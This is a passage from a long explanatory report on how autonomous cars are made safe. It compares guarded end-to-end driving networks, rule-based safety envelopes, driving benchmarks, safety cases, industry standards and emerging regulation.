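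A commercial system now has a similar design. NVIDIA announced that its DRIVE AV software, which went into the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end system for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the end-to-end system runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and reasons about the scene before it acts, while the parallel system is a safety-certified perception and planning stack. TechDefused's *nvidia at ces autonomous driving full stack push and vera rubin* reported from the launch that a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which of the two is active at any moment. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed the evaluator among the main parts of the system.

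That is the Simplex pattern in outline, but it comes with a Simplex guarantee only if the evaluator switches early enough in every situation the guarantee covers. Safety certification shows that a component meets a standard, which may require only good engineering practice and testing, so it does not prove that the evaluator meets this condition.

General Motors argues that a learned driver needs more than a guard around it. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at GM, compares four designs, one of which puts physical limits and road rules around an end-to-end model. Agarwal grants that this is safer than the bare model, but says that the model still needs as much data and that engineers still cannot inspect its reasoning or easily validate it. GM's compound system therefore also has the network produce readable outputs, such as a map and the tracks of nearby vehicles.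 The planner uses these outputs along with the network's internal representation, and the guardrails can use the outputs to test each planned path for collisions, road edges and safety margins.

The guardrails need the positions of other road users, which they get from the readable outputs. But those outputs and the planner rely on the same encoders, the layers that first process the sensor data. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path toward the pedestrian and the guardrails may fail to block it. A second stack with its own perception, like Nvidia's, is less exposed to this problem, though it may still fail on the same difficult scenes. Agarwal gives no figures for how GM's design performs.

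### The statistical argument for structure

In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) base Mobileye's argument for compound systems on the statistical distinction between two kinds of error in a learned system. Bias comes from a design too restricted to represent reality, and variance comes from fitting the training examples too closely and then failing on new ones. Passing all information through a list of objects adds bias because the list leaves things out, but it also reduces variance, so each part needs far less data. An end-to-end developer avoids the list and has to reduce variance with more driving data.

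They illustrate how slow that could be with a hypothetical fleet that already averages a million hours between critical failures. Its developer wants ten million, the target Mobileye discusses with carmakers. The fleet has a million cars, each driving an hour a day. The remaining failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a one in a billion chance of occurring in any hour of driving. The fleet meets one of these situations a day, the developer fixes each one perfectly, and the fleet reaches the target after about 900 fixes, which they estimate would take around three years.

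Under the example's own assumptions, the repairs would take longer. Each fix makes the next failure rarer, so with 200 situations left, the fleet meets one every five days. The waits add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years. But the example is only an illustration, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say that nobody knows the real shape of the long tail. A developer who finds one repair that covers fifty related situations would finish much sooner.

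The argument about intermediate outputs is stronger, because it does not depend on the shape of the tail. A car will seldom meet an unusual farm vehicle directly ahead, but it will pass one at the roadside much more often. A network trained only on steering and braking learns little from the roadside vehicle, which does not affect the driving, while a network that must also label vehicles learns from every one it sees. This supports adding structure to a learned system, but that structure need not include a hand-written planner.

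Supporters of engineered rules also point out that end-to-end systems still rely on hand-written code. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data, and a mistake in the code that selects data may be harder to find than one in the code that controls the car. Their best evidence that engineered structure does not limit performance too much is Waymo's success, although Waymo's driver combines large learned models with a separate validation layer.

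### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how real road conditions affect the RSS formula. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so this criticism came from people who wanted the method to succeed.

They found that the formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it misses collisions before then. Suppose a car doing 30 metres per second comes up behind a loaded lorry doing 15. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the lorry at only 2, with ρ and a as before. The formula gives a safe gap of about 19 metres, but the car closes about 32 metres before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry. The formula misses this because the calculated stopping positions still put the car behind the lorry. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard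 than the front one, so the theorem still holds, but a designer who used the formula for these two vehicles would set a gap too short to prevent a crash. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected version.

The values that go into the formula are harder to repair. Tyres can grip only so much, and on a bend some of that grip goes into turning. A downhill slope works against the brakes. Worn pads or a puddle may weaken the car's own braking, while the driver ahead may have fitted better tyres. In snow, two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip if one is in the cleared wheel tracks and the other is slightly to the side. To show the effect, they calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with various braking abilities, given here in multiples of *g*:

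| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at 0.7–1.0 g | Front car brakes at over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 621 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 26 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 2 m | 41 m | 72 m |

A single gap that is safe in all these conditions has to be 727 metres long. On a dry summer day, other drivers would not tolerate a gap that long, and one of them would pull into it at once.

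Koopman and colleagues reject feeding probabilities into the formula, which would shorten the gaps but give up the proof. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with strict limits on conditions such as grip and slope. One region might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe gap for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The car can use probabilities to choose the region. Near freezing, it would switch to a region for icy roads before it reached a bridge, and if a ball rolled into the street, it would drive as if a child were about to follow.

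They acknowledge that this might look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and to some extent it is. The proof within each region is sound, but a passenger's safety now depends on how often the car picks the wrong region, which is a statistical question. The approach still helps, because engineers can test for wrong choices and make the car fall back on a more cautious region whenever the choice is uncertain.

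### Whether a gated car can still drive

Manheim suggested putting a learned driver behind a gate of simple, provable code that blocks any action the rules forbid. One commenter expected that the gate would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or let through actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal, but saw no reason to think it impossible. Most of the rules are limits on speed and distance, which are easy to check. The hardest to check is the duty to avoid other people's accidents where possible, but the guarantee that the car will not be at fault does not depend on it.

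The recorded drives near Munich answer part of the objection. In busy traffic, a gate that assumes lawful behaviour interfered with under 2 per cent of checks, so such a gate can be permissive enough for practical driving. Of the 54 false alarms, 33 occurred because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules, and the checker therefore had to allow for oncoming drivers turning across the car's path. Without any assumptions about lawful behaviour, the regions would spread across neighbouring lanes within seconds and the checker would reject most plans.

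The two halves of the objection are connected because engineers can nearly always make a gate less restrictive by assuming more about how other people will behave, but each added assumption can fail and allow a crash that the proof does not rule out. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems for end-to-end driving.

On a street of parked cars, designers might assume that a child could step out five metres ahead at any moment. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 19 km/h or less. Koopman and colleagues note that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would bring a city to a standstill. They suggest launching cars that stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then raising the limit for one kind of situation at a time as engineers validate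 it.

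## The case for learning the whole driving task

A safety envelope blocks dangerous plans but does not choose among the safe ones. A car behind a slow cyclist can wait, pass now or pass after the next bend, and it may choose badly every time without breaking the envelope's rules. Supporters of end-to-end driving think such choices make up most of driving, and that people cannot write rules for them well enough for a program to follow.

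### Judgement that is hard to write as rules

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, made this argument in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer vision conference. He said Tesla used to build separate modules because they were easier to debug, but its engineers found human values very hard to put into code. Even braking for an obstacle requires a compromise between the discomfort of braking late and the delay of braking early, and the best compromise depends on the speed and the situation.

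He often uses the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through the water or enter the oncoming lane, and a rule against either would force it to do the other. He called this a "tiny trolley problem" in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and, if none is in sight, how much of the road is visible.

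Instead of writing a separate rule for every combination, engineers can have a modular planner assign one penalty to driving through water and another to crossing the centre line, then take the path with the lowest total. But crossing the line is nearly harmless on a straight, empty road and very dangerous near the top of a hill, so the penalty has to vary with visibility, the speed of local traffic, and other conditions. Elluswamy thinks that training on human driving can capture these trade-offs and that explicit code cannot, at least not well.

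He also showed a Tesla waiting for one straggling chicken to finish crossing a road, and another backing away from geese that were standing still. He joked that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell the two cases apart. The clips show that the network can make such distinctions, but not how often it gets them wrong, because Tesla chose which clips to show.

People still have to write values down when a driving system is trained. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the reinforcement learning stage rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Somebody has to decide how much smoothness to give up for a wider margin, and Nebot and Berrio Perez list reward design among the difficulties.

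### Edging round a double-parked van

Suppose a van has stopped 25 metres ahead in the car's lane on a two-way street, with its hazard lights flashing and its rear doors open. The car can queue behind the van or edge round it through the oncoming lane.

If the perception module passes on only a class, a box and a speed, the planner receives "van, 25 metres, stationary" whether the van is parked or waiting at a red light. Pulling out to pass it would be a mistake if it is waiting at the light. Raquel Urtasun, who later founded the driverless-truck company Waabi, worked on this distinction at Uber. In *Raquel Urtasun Uber* (2026), a recording of a talk from those years, she showed a network that estimates how likely each vehicle is to be parked rather than coming to a stop.

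Engineers could therefore add a "parked" flag to the interface, but the flag would not show how likely the van is to be parked. That probability might be 98 per cent on one street and only 60 per cent on another. If the module sets the flag whenever the probability is above half, the planner pulls out in both cases, despite a 40 per cent chance in the second that the van is about to move. Passing the probability itself to the planner would fix this.

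The van also hides part of the oncoming lane. A list with no oncoming car on it looks the same whether the lane is empty or out of view, so the interface also needs a map of hidden areas. Without one, the planner has no basis for creeping out a little to look, as a careful driver would.

A modular team could fix each of these losses, but end-to-end developers expect new ones to keep appearing. At the next van, for example, a courier may be waving the car through. The end-to-end planner uses internal layers that can carry any detail that proved useful in training. Those layers still compress the scene, so they may lose details that seldom mattered in training. Guan and colleagues warn that end-to-end designs that reduce a scene to a small set of objects can miss small obstacles and unusual things.

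### Tuning the parts together

Errors also build up between parts that different teams tune. Suppose a detector places the near side of every van half a metre too close to the car, and the planning team compensates by letting the car pass closer to the detected edge. When the perception team corrects the detector, the car starts passing vans too closely. Urtasun told Scale Events that engineers had to retune every module in turn after each change, and that even a very small change could take almost three months or more to reach production.

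In end-to-end training, the detector and the planner adapt to each other automatically. Critics worry that retraining a network to fix one mistake will cause another. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy said this happens with modular systems, where developers fix one thing, break something else and have to go back. He argued that a large enough model can train on all the known cases together. That helps only with cases somebody has collected, and he accepted that developers still need good tests to catch new faults before release.

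Tesla collects these cases from its customers' cars, which can supply roughly 500 years of driving a day. Most of this driving is uneventful, so software in the cars picks out rare scenes, such as a fire engine crossing. Elluswamy expects the system to improve as Tesla adds data and computing power, whereas a team writing rules by hand has to work through more and more special cases. He connects this to the "bitter lesson", an observation among AI researchers that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge.

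Some evidence suggests that broad training carries over to new conditions. Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese driving data, according to Elluswamy, who showed a car reversing a long way along a mountain road to let another car pass. Waabi (2026) reports that a model trained to drive a Peterbilt truck drove a Volvo, with different sensors and controls, from the first mile and without further training. These demonstrations are striking, but neither company gave a failure rate with them.

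### Learning the wrong reason to brake

Elluswamy concedes that learning the whole task makes it much harder to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns. He estimates that 30 seconds of input to a Tesla amounts to about two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. The output is roughly two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, many patterns will coincide with braking by chance, and the network might learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches.

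In what researchers call causal confusion, a network copies the right action but bases it on something that merely accompanies the cause. The blog qwagrox gives the example of a driver who stops behind another car at a red light. The brake lights ahead come on just before the driver brakes, so a network may learn to respond to brake lights and ignore the traffic light. Braking behind a braking car is usually sensible, but the network may fail to stop when its car reaches the junction first and has no brake lights to follow.

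More recordings of queues would only reinforce the mistake. Recordings of cars that arrive first would help, and so would edited scenes in which only the traffic light changes. Guan and colleagues recommend such edits for finding out what a network relies on, but say they are expensive to produce at scale.

A simpler shortcut has distorted test results. A car travelling steadily at 10 metres per second will probably be about 30 metres further on in three seconds, and a network can predict that from the car's speed without using the cameras. Guan and colleagues cite research showing that some tests that compare the network's proposed path with the path a human took are vulnerable to this shortcut.

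### Small errors that grow

A second weakness of imitation learning is that its examples come from the road positions competent drivers keep to. If the network drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it reaches a position with fewer training examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so the number of decisions *T* is 600, and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance (ε) of being the first mistake. If the car always recovers immediately, it will make ε*T* bad decisions on average, or 0.06. If it never recovers and every later decision is also bad, the average is about ε*T*²/2, or 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average but roughly quadruples the second. Real systems fall between these two cases.

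The remedy is to train the network on recoveries. ChauffeurNet, a 2019 system, trained on recorded driving that had been altered to put the car slightly off course, so that the network could learn to steer back. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the network trains on the results of its own mistakes. This objection is therefore strongest against imitation alone.

### What the driving tests measure

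In an open-loop test, the network proposes a path for a recorded scene but never drives it, so a mistake has no consequences. In a closed-loop test the network drives, usually in a simulator, and each action affects what happens next. Elluswamy warns that a network can look excellent in open-loop tests and still drive badly. Guan and colleagues compare the main public tests:

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
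|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, open-loop | How close the proposed path is to the human driver's | Recovery from mistakes, and other paths that are just as safe |
| NAVSIM | Safety, progress and comfort of a proposed path in a real recording | The reactions of other road users |
| Bench2Drive | Closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator | Differences between CARLA and real roads |
| WOD-E2E | Agreement with the paths that human raters prefer in rare scenes | What would happen if the car followed the path |

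The choice of test can change how driving systems rank. NAVSIM's safety-based scores predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human driver's path does, but some systems still rank differently in closed-loop tests. Guan and colleagues therefore advise against naming a single best method.

Some of the newest systems are vision-language-action models, which connect images and language to driving actions. SimLingo (2025), one such model, has driven closed-loop routes in CARLA. EMMA (2025) writes its planned path as text, and Guan and colleagues list only offline evidence for this model. They want developers to show that the language improves the driving, since a model can give a persuasive explanation and still choose a poor path.

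Fail2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, measures how much a model's performance drops when researchers make a controlled change to the driving conditions. Strong models can get much worse under these changes, and their average scores hide the drop. Such a drop is more worrying than a low average, because a model that has learned to drive should cope with the changes better than one that has only learned to do well on the test.

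None of this settles whether learned planners drive better than hand-written ones. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end networks had begun to surpass modular systems in performance and comfort by 2024–2025. Guan and colleagues report no head-to-head scores against rule-based planners, and they note that companies with driverless systems may not publish comparable results.

Researchers often use rule-based planners as teachers in the CARLA simulator. The simulator gives the teacher the exact position of every object, and a network learns to copy its driving from camera images. Hand-written rules can evidently drive well enough to teach when perception is perfect. But the teacher may slow for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, and the network then learns to slow for no visible reason. LEAD, a 2026 system, reduces this problem by limiting the teacher to information closer to what the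 cameras capture.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a system avoids rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, a system that passes 1,000 independent scenarios could still fail in up to 0.3 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. As Elluswamy said in June, a car can drive safely for a year and then have one incident that stops the whole programme.

### How Tesla and Wayve try to earn confidence

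Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of building an end-to-end system. Tesla has trained a second neural network to act as a simulator. It takes recent video along with the car's steering and acceleration, and generates the next frames for all eight cameras. The driving network responds to those frames with new steering and acceleration, and the loop repeats.

Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures. In one, a Tesla came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In a generated version of the scene, newer software gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also change a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in.

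The generated scene left out a stop sign. Elluswamy said this was not the important detail, and he was probably right for that test, but in a very large set of generated scenes somebody has to find out which omissions matter. Tesla can also train the simulator on the same data as the driving network, so a hazard missing from the data may be missing from both. Elluswamy replies that engineers can verify the two independently because the simulator trains differently and can use information the driving network lacks.

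Tesla's engineers can also have the driving network produce readable outputs, such as traffic lights, road edges, a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. If the car passes too close to a parked vehicle, they can check whether the network misjudged its position. Elluswamy says this gives "some guarantees" about safety. But he also says that only the control commands matter in the car, and that engineers can detach the other outputs when it drives. Even a correct reconstruction does not show that the network used it to steer, so these outputs are better for diagnosing failures than for ruling them out.

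Wayve, a British company, sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, explained in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company wants one large model it can adapt quickly to each customer's application. Wayve is working on safety validation methods with the University of Warwick in a project called DriveSafeAI, which covers scenario generation, system architecture, model evaluation and checks on simulators, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that the methods should apply to fully end-to-end systems and adapt to new operational design domains. They may eventually produce good evidence about Wayve's cars, but having a way to collect evidence does not show that the cars are safe.

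### What Waabi means by "verifiable"

Waabi makes the strongest claim. In a television interview, *'Working with regulators in order to make it possible'* (2026), Urtasun said that the company had the only verifiable end-to-end system and could "actually prove that the system is safe". She did not say what kind of proof she meant, and Waabi repeated the word "verifiable" in its June announcement without defining it.

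Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled* describes a modular system whose readable intermediate outputs let Waabi trace and validate each decision. With the double-parked van, engineers could check whether the system had classified the van as parked and detected that it hid the oncoming lane. This is an advantage over a network that outputs only steering, but examining decisions one at a time does not prove that every decision will be safe.

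Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) sets out to "prove" "the absence of unreasonable risk", in the sense of making a safety case for it. Waabi also checks that steering and braking commands stay within approved limits, which could stop an absurd command but not a normal turn into the wrong lane. Critics of learned components worry most about unknown hazards, but Waabi does not require its safety case to cover them because nobody can reasonably expect them.

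Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Waabi says its simulator is accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads (Transport Topics, *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*). The company compares a digital copy of a truck with the real one. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the simulator scored 99.7 per cent for realism and that Waabi had called on its rivals to publish their own scores.

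Publishing the 99.7 per cent score is useful, since outsiders would otherwise have to take the simulator on trust. But Waabi can compare the simulated truck with the real one only in situations that the real one has driven, and those will include few crashes, if any. The missing 0.3 per cent could be a harmless error of a few centimetres everywhere or a serious error in one rare scene, so it is not a failure rate.

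Waabi first ran its trucks with no one inside in October 2025, on a closed course. For those runs, it supplemented the driving model with backup steering, braking, power and computing, and with a system that monitors the truck for faults and chooses a fallback, according to Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025).

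## The case for an argued safety case instead of a guarantee

Waabi's phrase "the absence of unreasonable risk" comes from standards that carmakers already use, and it describes a much weaker goal than a guarantee. Many safety engineers think it is the right goal because they believe nobody can guarantee how a car will behave on public roads, whether its planner is hand-coded or learned. They think a developer should instead write a safety case and give it to reviewers who look for flaws.

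Koopman is a prominent advocate of this view and led the drafting of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Waymo also holds a version of this view. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) set out the company's method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* and say its rigour does not amount to "safety guarantees". Every activity carries some risk, so they think the public has to agree on how much is acceptable.

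Koopman helped to organise a 2024 seminar on autonomous systems. Its report, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues' *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, describes formal proofs as dependent on context. A safety case that relies on a formal proof must therefore also include an argument that the context assumed in the proof matches conditions on the road.

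### Building a case for one crossing

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. The writer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence looks good. The developer has to respond to each defeater by refuting it, changing the system or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their method for writing safety cases.

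Suppose the top claim is that a car yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings. The car finds pedestrians with a trained network and drives at up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h). It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 24 metres to stop. A small case, with invented test results, might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
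|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has defined "yield" correctly: stop for anyone on the crossing or stepping towards it | Traffic law and recordings of careful drivers | Someone in a wheelchair may wait two metres back from the kerb | Include people who wait near the crossing |
| The detector reports each of these people before the car is within 24 metres | 30,000 recorded approaches with no misses | Only 300 of them involved a wheelchair user | Record more wheelchair users |
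| The car stops in time once the detector reports someone | A proof about stopping distance, and brake tests | Wet leaves may weaken the braking | Estimate the grip and slow down earlier |
| The car can see people early enough | A survey of sight lines | A van may park beside the crossing | Slow to 22 km/h if the view opens only 8 metres ahead |

The developer still cannot define a pedestrian in pixels, but can say what the detector has to achieve at a crossing and count how often it fails. Troubitsyna and colleagues similarly recommend attaching measurements to requirements instead of looking for a "safety metric" for the network alone, because they consider safety a property of the whole system.

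If the 30,000 approaches are independent and typical, the 3/*n* rule puts the detector's miss rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. For wheelchair users, the same rule gives a bound of only 1 in 100. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be enough, because it would allow a fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day at crossings to miss ten of them daily. Most of those misses would probably not end in a collision, because the detector may find the person a moment later or the person may wait. But that is a separate claim with no evidence in the table, so a reviewer should reject this case as it stands.

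Retraining the detector would weaken the evidence from the 30,000 approaches but leave the proof about stopping distance intact.

### Four standards and four ways to fail

The top claim needs a standard of acceptability. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how this and related definitions work in three of the main standards. A fourth standard, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

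| Standard | Example at the crossing | What developers have to do | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | A camera cable breaks and the car sees nobody | Find hazards caused by malfunctions and reduce the risk of each | No methods of their own; many of the software techniques do not fit |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Everything works as designed, but the detector misses a person carrying a mattress | Find the conditions that expose gaps in the requirements or limits of the technology | Covers their errors, but is ambiguous about how to assess them |
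| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The training data contained nobody carrying a mattress | Set safety goals for the AI, check the quality and coverage of its data, and monitor it in use | Its whole subject |
| UL 4600 (2022) | Any of these, or a hazard that nobody foresaw | Argue that the whole system is acceptably safe, and keep the argument current | Part of the wider argument |

ISO 26262 grades hazards partly by controllability, meaning how easily people can avoid the harm once something goes wrong, which is an awkward measure for a car with no driver. The standard also lets developers assess hazards one at a time, while UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up their risks. Five hundred unrelated hazards, each with a one in a billion chance of causing harm in an hour, would together cause harm once every two million hours on average.

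Koopman and Widen object to ISO 21448 mainly because developers are supposed to find enough of the hazards before release. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards and a car meets each one, on average, once in 100 million hours. The car will then meet one of them every 10,000 hours on average. A test fleet that drives 100,000 hours will find about ten, and fixing those leaves about 9,990. UL 4600 allows for this by requiring developers to admit how uncertain they are at launch and to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false assumption in the safety case. At the crossing, one indicator might be how often the detector first detects a pedestrian less than 24 metres away.

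Koopman and Widen also argue that low total risk isn't enough. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, 150 of them pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 500, 300 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but many people would reject the exchange. Koopman and Widen would therefore have the safety case show that a system meets several constraints, including low overall risk. Others might limit the harm to a particular group or require the car to stop fully at stop signs.

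Their examples include cases in which a maneuver meant to be safe caused harm. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, often by stopping in the way. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain may have few collisions but still delay an ambulance.

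### What developers have published

Waymo's method covers some of these concerns. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves new software for a particular use. They include predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules, cybersecurity and cars that get stranded. In one set of tests, another road user creates a sudden conflict, and engineers compare the software's response with that of a modelled human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict.

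Waymo combines the results by judgement, because nobody can yet add risks from such different sources into one figure. The company's Safety Board can restrict a release by excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's mileage or starting with a few cars. These limits reduce the harm a hidden fault can do, but they provide no evidence that the fault is absent.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, presents a framework based on Assurance 2.0 for end-to-end driving. It divides a vehicle's development into 15 stages, from collecting requirements to updating cars in service. At each stage, it covers the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how well the developer has checked each of these. A full safety case would have at least 150 parts.

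The paper works through three of them for Wayve's driving system. The evidence for the people who test it is their CVs and a report on whether each person is qualified. The evidence for monitoring after release is a set of documented methods that have passed an audit. These are sensible things to check, but a well-qualified team can follow audited procedures and still produce a network that misses pedestrians. The paper gives no driving results. It also acknowledges that its measures of evidence are qualitative and "insufficient" for complex evidence, and leaves putting numbers on confidence to future work.

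*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a newer hazard. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can accept spoken or written instructions, so a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. The paper presents two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, and applies both to SimLingo. It considers nine situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing.

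The top claim, that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe", applies only in the CARLA simulator with a camera as the sole sensor. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, uncertainty, and inconsistent perception to later work. These gaps are large, because whether "reverse" is a safe instruction depends on whether the car has detected the person behind it. Their procedure also searches the system's documents for evidence to support each claim but has no separate step for finding defeaters.

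### What the law accepts as evidence

The UN regulation on automated driving systems comes closest to putting this approach into law. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will also have to record safety-related data from their vehicles.

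The forum voted for the regulation in June, but it is not yet in force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

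In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 already allowed authorities to approve fully automated vehicles after examining the manufacturer's safety documents, auditing its safety management and testing the vehicle. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only vehicles built in small series. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act depends on further regulations, and as of 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

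Under American federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that, as Koopman and Widen explain, mostly test specific features of conventional cars. NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall if a pattern of incidents points to a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A company therefore doesn't have to show the federal government beforehand that its software yields at crossings.

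This may change. The Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA also plans to consult on ways to assess their performance, and expects to produce objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Two laboratories can push the same dummy onto a crossing and get the same result, and a company cannot use an argument to excuse a failure. But developers can train for a published test, and a car that stops for the dummy may still fail to stop for a person carrying a mattress. A safety case can cover far more situations, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

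States can add their own conditions. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to certify that they had tested their driverless vehicles and were satisfied that the vehicles were safe for public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also approves where and when each company may operate. A Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission includes a map and description of the operating conditions the department approved on 21 November 2025. The state can also tighten the conditions later. Sinkewicz reported that it barred Waymo's cars from California freeways in November 2026.

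### Who checks the argument

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to sell the car writes it. Under UL 4600, the company also has some freedom to define "safe". The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is.

Waymo has tried to counter this. Its template has one column for the limitations of each argument and another for the alternatives the company rejected and why. Different people write the case and run the evaluations, and another reviewer checks for bias. This is better than letting engineers evaluate their own work, but everyone involved is inside the company.

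The school bus recall shows what such a review can miss. Waymo's published criteria include obeying traffic rules and checking whether collision performance has worsened since earlier releases. If Waymo applied these criteria to its August 2025 software, they did not stop a release that made cars drive past stopped school buses. The criteria also provide for monitoring after release, and Waymo recalled the software, but only after the faulty version was on the road.

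Outsiders can rarely check a safety case themselves. Favarò and Waymo's other safety researchers described their 2023 publication as a methods paper, not the safety case itself, and the template's evidence column links to internal documents. Researchers have published a complete case for SMIRK, a learned emergency braking system for pedestrians, but SMIRK performs one narrow task. A company with a whole driving system has commercial reasons to keep its test results private. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* argues that safety cases would give regulators an unprecedented view of how each developer decides that its system is ready. That would help only if the regulators have the time and expertise to challenge what they read.

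Frequent software updates make the reviewers' job harder. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite research that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. A case with 150 parts may be out of date soon after a reviewer finishes reading it, particularly if each update includes a retrained network.

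Critics also point out that "absence of unreasonable risk" contains no number. Waymo sets targets internally, but the 2025 paper leaves them out and says that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of one death in ten million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure from driving alone, which is more than it could drive before launch. A single figure also would not show a shift of harm onto pedestrians, which is one of Koopman and Widen's concerns.

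These are good reasons not to rely on one number for the whole car, but they do not justify leaving numbers out of the sub-claims. Tests can disprove a developer's claim that the detector's miss rate at crossings is below 1 in 10,000, whereas the developer can defend a claim that it "performs acceptably" after almost any result.

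## Can a driving network be formally verified?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Besides running it on test images, a computer can calculate limits on its output for every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. This is formal verification, and it does not require anyone to understand what the network's weights mean. Researchers have proved properties of networks that steer aircraft away from collisions and of networks that classify photographs, so some learned components can be verified. Verification is much less feasible for networks that drive from camera images.

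### Pushing a range of inputs through a network

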